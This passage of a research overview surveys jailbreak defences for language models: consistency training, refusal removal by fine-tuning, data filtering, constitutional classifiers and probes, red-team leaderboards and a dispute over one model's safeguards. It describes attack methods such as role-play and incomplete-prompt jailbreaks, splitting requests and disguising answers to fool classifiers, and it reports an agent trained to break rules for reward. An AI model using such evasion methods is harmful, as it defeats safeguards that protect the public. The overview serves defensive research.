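and adjusts the student to reduce the average difference, until it responds to the jailbreak as the teacher responds to the plain request. Older versions had the student copy answers that the teacher had written in advance, and the researchers found that students then tended to memorise the surface of the training examples.

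Models trained with the new method on just 100 harmful requests resisted about 99% of attacks using 100 other requests, even though the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The older method did worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports 87% as the share of attacks resisted in one place and as the share that succeeded in another. The older method also substantially reduced some models' abilities, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test, but the new method largely avoided such losses.

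The training and test sets contained different harmful requests but the same general kind of jailbreak, which reframes a request through role-play or a similar story. The attacking model could invent other kinds, but it wasn't set up to try ciphers or rare languages. The method also needs a plain version of each request that the model being trained already refuses, and someone still has to choose which kinds of jailbreak to train on.

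Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested new kinds of input more directly and got a much worse result. They studied jailbreaks that leave a harmful request as an unfinished sentence, which a model tends to complete before it refuses. They sorted the endings into nine types and trained a small Llama model to refuse immediately on three of them. It improved clearly on only some of those three, and it became easier to jailbreak on most of the six types it hadn't seen. The same training made a small Qwen model refuse sooner but give harmful answers more often, perhaps because that model normally redirects a request to something safe instead of refusing it. Kim and colleagues think the models learned to spot distinctive phrases. Han and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the older consistency training.

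The most encouraging transfer came in November, from a different problem. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on tasks in which breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on the use of a paid service, earned more reward than obeying it. When the reward counted only the work done, the agent learned to break rules, and on one task it did so profitably in 97.9% of attempts even though only a quarter of the training tasks offered that temptation. Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the record of the agent's actions showed a violation:

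reward = value of the work − λ × (1 if the agent broke a rule, otherwise 0)

The resulting caution carried over to new wordings, and the agent used wider permissions when the instructions granted them. On 32 unseen tasks where the rules about evidence changed partway through, it finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained only on the work, though both agents completed all the work.

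Unlike a model facing jailbreaks, Shen's agent had instructions that stated the rules and a program that could check every action for violations, so training could cover many situations with little effort and without mistakes. Nobody has an equally reliable automatic check for whether an arbitrary answer is harmful. Still, the comparison with Kim and colleagues suggests that transfer depends heavily on what the training rewards, since a model that learns to refuse a particular phrase gains little beyond that phrase, while one that has to follow a rule in many different situations may learn the rule.

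### Open-weight models

All these methods depend on the attacker being unable to change the model. Attackers can change open-weight models, and fine-tuning away their refusals takes very little effort. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six training steps, the model complied with 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%.

Shallow safety training helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. The safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the opening words of a harmful answer, so training on such answers produces the largest errors and corrections at those words, which are the same words the refusals depend on. Even fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that keeps the model's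 predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. It limited the success rate of the harmful-examples attack to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use this method, but someone who has downloaded the model can fine-tune it without the constraint.

Deeper safety training only slowed this attack, and there may be a more general reason why. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Jiaming Ji and colleagues argued that models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset gets worse roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. On this theory, the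 model loses its safety behaviour first because safety datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets.

The experiments matched this. The researchers trained models on safe answers and then on varying amounts of unsafe ones, and the safe behaviour fell quickly and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. This is close to what Wei and colleagues feared. But the models had only a few billion parameters, and the experiments tested what happens when people retrain a model, not whether its refusals cover a new cipher.

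If pretraining shapes a model's behaviour more strongly than later training does, developers could try to teach safety during pretraining, for example by adding documents that describe AI systems behaving well. The results so far are mixed at best. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests between models trained on such documents and models trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly.

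Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to check them, which added less than 1% to the total computation. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than existing safeguards added after pretraining could.

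Filtering closes the gap by reducing what the model can do instead of extending what it refuses. A jailbreak in any language or cipher fails if the model doesn't know the answer. The method suits specialised knowledge that is easy to separate from the rest, such as some of the biology of dangerous pathogens. It would do much less against fraud or harassment, which need only ordinary writing skills, and filtering out everything useful for hacking would probably also remove much of what a good programmer needs to know. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them.

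## Can defences around the model close the gap, and do specialists expect them to?

Developers who run a model on their own servers can supplement its refusals by putting safety classifiers around it, monitoring its reasoning and searching past conversations for misuse. This approach is called defence in depth. Each layer misses some attacks, but an attacker has to get past all of them. A second layer adds more protection if it misses different attacks from the first. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks.

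### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a defence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain that they turned to classifiers partly because training a model on successful attacks didn't reliably generalize, for example from ordinary text to code. Their method has three steps:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
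2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks.
3. The developers fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers. They include many harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't block too much.

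The answer classifier works while the main model is still writing. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. To teach it to recognize harm early, the developers minimise

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over t of (error in judging the whole answer from its first t tokens)

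where λ is a weight that they choose.

The translated and disguised examples directly address mismatched generalization by broadening the training data without anyone having to write each example. Competing objectives also matter less, because a classifier doesn't have to follow the user's instructions.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by a prototype defence, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the guarded model also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it useless as a product.

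Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The main model alone blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts that used methods the developers had kept out of the training data, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. The system with classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. The blocking rates come from a fixed collection of attacks, not from people trying to break the new version.

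Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked safe to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Because this took more computing power, they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

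In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations:

probability of harm = σ(w · activations + b)

Training determines w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
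|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is thin. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found only one serious jailbreak of the final version, meaning one that answered more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. At the first system's rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain some of the difference.

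In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final version got the model to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Does a classifier need to understand everything the model does?

Wei and colleagues' principle of safety-capability parity suggests that a small classifier will fail whenever the main model can interpret something the classifier can't. The evidence partly supports this. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones were more robust, and the larger request classifiers also handled unfamiliar attacks better.

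But a classifier has an easier task than the model it guards. Detecting that an answer is about making a nerve agent takes much less knowledge than writing the answer. A classifier can also block messages it can't decode, and Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation. A developer can therefore make up for some of a classifier's lack of understanding by having it block uncertain cases, though it will then refuse some legitimate requests.

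Disguising requests also worsens the answers attackers get. Two of the attacks that split up requests and disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Defenders can't count on this for long, since Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

The probe comes closest to parity. If the main model has decoded a hidden message, its internal activations may reveal the content, and the probe can use them with almost no extra computation. Mistakes also overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, so the probe is a useful second layer. Like circuit breakers, though, it could still miss a new cipher.

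These classifiers cover only the subjects in their constitutions. In the published tests, the subject was weapons capable of mass casualties, on which developers can separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well. For subjects without a classifier, the model's safety training is still the main defence.

### What it costs to break a leading model

In July 2026 FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compared the safeguards of four companies' leading models. FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

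| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, and nobody found a jailbreak at that price. All the estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

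FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". This seems right for the attacks it tested, since two companies had already stopped them after more than a year of work on layered defences. Newer models from other companies don't automatically catch up. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, unlike Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

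The claim covers only fixed attacks, because FAR.AI didn't test methods that keep changing an attack in response to the model's answers. Those methods often work best against well-defended models. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the model's release. FAR.AI warns that passing its test doesn't certify a model as secure.

The safeguards on more recent models still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts at 1.4% would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But one harmful answer gives an attacker much less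 than a universal jailbreak would, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice the attacker.

Gray Swan also ran a public red-teaming contest that month. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model.

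Some developers have done far less. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading model because of a jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners.

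The government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June it placed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, and because it couldn't check users' nationality, it suspended access for everyone. Officials asked for guardrails that nobody could circumvent, but Anthropic answered that no developer can currently promise this.

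The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. The company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

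Anthropic also said it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a "safety margin" that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches first. The company classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as a minor one that reached only this margin.

There is a reasonable case for the government's caution even if Anthropic was right about the code. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and the Amazon report showed that those safeguards had at least one hole. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in concluding that the hole was small.

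Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The 99% figure applies only to one technique that the developers already knew about. The repair was enough to end the restriction but didn't meet the officials' original demand. Anthropic still considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

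### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was harder to settle because companies and governments had no common measure of severity. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
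- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers find or obtain it?

The total determines the level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. That jailbreak would have been serious just before then but would rate 0 now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

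If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, the Amazon jailbreak would probably rate 0 too. The rule makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it means that one powerful model with poor safeguards lowers the rating of jailbreaks in every other model, because it gives attackers a better starting point.

Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November, modelled on the standard scores for software vulnerabilities. Outside researchers will also want a say in the ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to fix them.

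### Why many security researchers are sceptical

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr are two of the best-known researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. They have spent years breaking defences that looked strong when published. Both co-wrote *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which warns that another decade of work may produce little. That is the title of the version for a 2026 conference; the paper first appeared as "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". Carlini and the lead author, Javier Rando, now work at Anthropic, so this pessimism isn't confined to critics of AI companies.

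Their pessimism comes from work on image recognition. Researchers there tried to stop attackers from changing a classifier's answer by altering each pixel very slightly, for instance by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. The problem was simple and anyone could check whether an attack had worked, but it is still largely unsolved after more than a decade.

Image classifiers also remained easy to fool as they became more capable. Carlini and others noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that small changes to their inputs could reduce even systems with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. They called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", because a system can improve at its task without becoming harder to fool. If language models are similar, greater capability alone won't close the gap.

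Rando and colleagues think language models are a harder case:

- **Harm is hard to define.** A wrong label on an image is easy to detect, but even people who aren't experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, and an attack may fool that model too.
- **Attackers can write anything.** Nobody has found a useful equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, so a defender can't prove that a system resists every allowed attack.
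- **Strong attacks are hard to find automatically.** With images, a computer can calculate which changes do the most damage. Text doesn't allow this so easily, and the best attacks have often come from people, so a defence may pass a test only because the test was weak.

Scores from *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, illustrate the last problem. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 out of 100 against two fixed collections of jailbreaks, but only 38 against an attack that keeps rewriting its request based on the model's answers. Claude 4.5 scored 96 against the same adaptive attack, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 99. Those two scores show real progress against one well-known method, but they don't show how the models would do against an expert who designs an attack for them.

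Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than securing image classifiers, because some outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, are unacceptable in any context. They reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack and that layered defences have protected users. But they think the worst case has barely improved, and that secret, complicated defences make this harder for outsiders to check.

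### Is a high enough price sufficient?

An imperfect defence can still provide security if breaking it costs more than most attackers can afford. Bank vaults work this way, and FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars for the same reason.

Partial protection can also go a long way when an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues considered a weapons process with many steps, and assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

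P = 0.6^N

where N is the number of steps. For ten steps this is about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The calculation also gives little comfort where one good answer is enough, as it may be with a software vulnerability.

Gleave, who has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, doubted until recently that developers could stop determined people from misusing AI. He is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with him. His reasons include better monitoring of models' reasoning and internal states, and the strong performance of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against weapons requests.

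Gleave and the sceptics are partly answering different questions. Rando and colleagues ask whether anyone can build a defence that withstands the best possible attack, and whether researchers could tell if someone had. Gleave asks whether the attackers most likely to cause a catastrophe will give up or get caught before they succeed. A defence that fails against the best possible attack could still stop those attackers.

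The effort a jailbreak takes can fall, though. Once someone publishes a working method, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it, and UK AISI has already automated part of the search for jailbreaks. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any surrounding defences, and for such models Gleave is more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.
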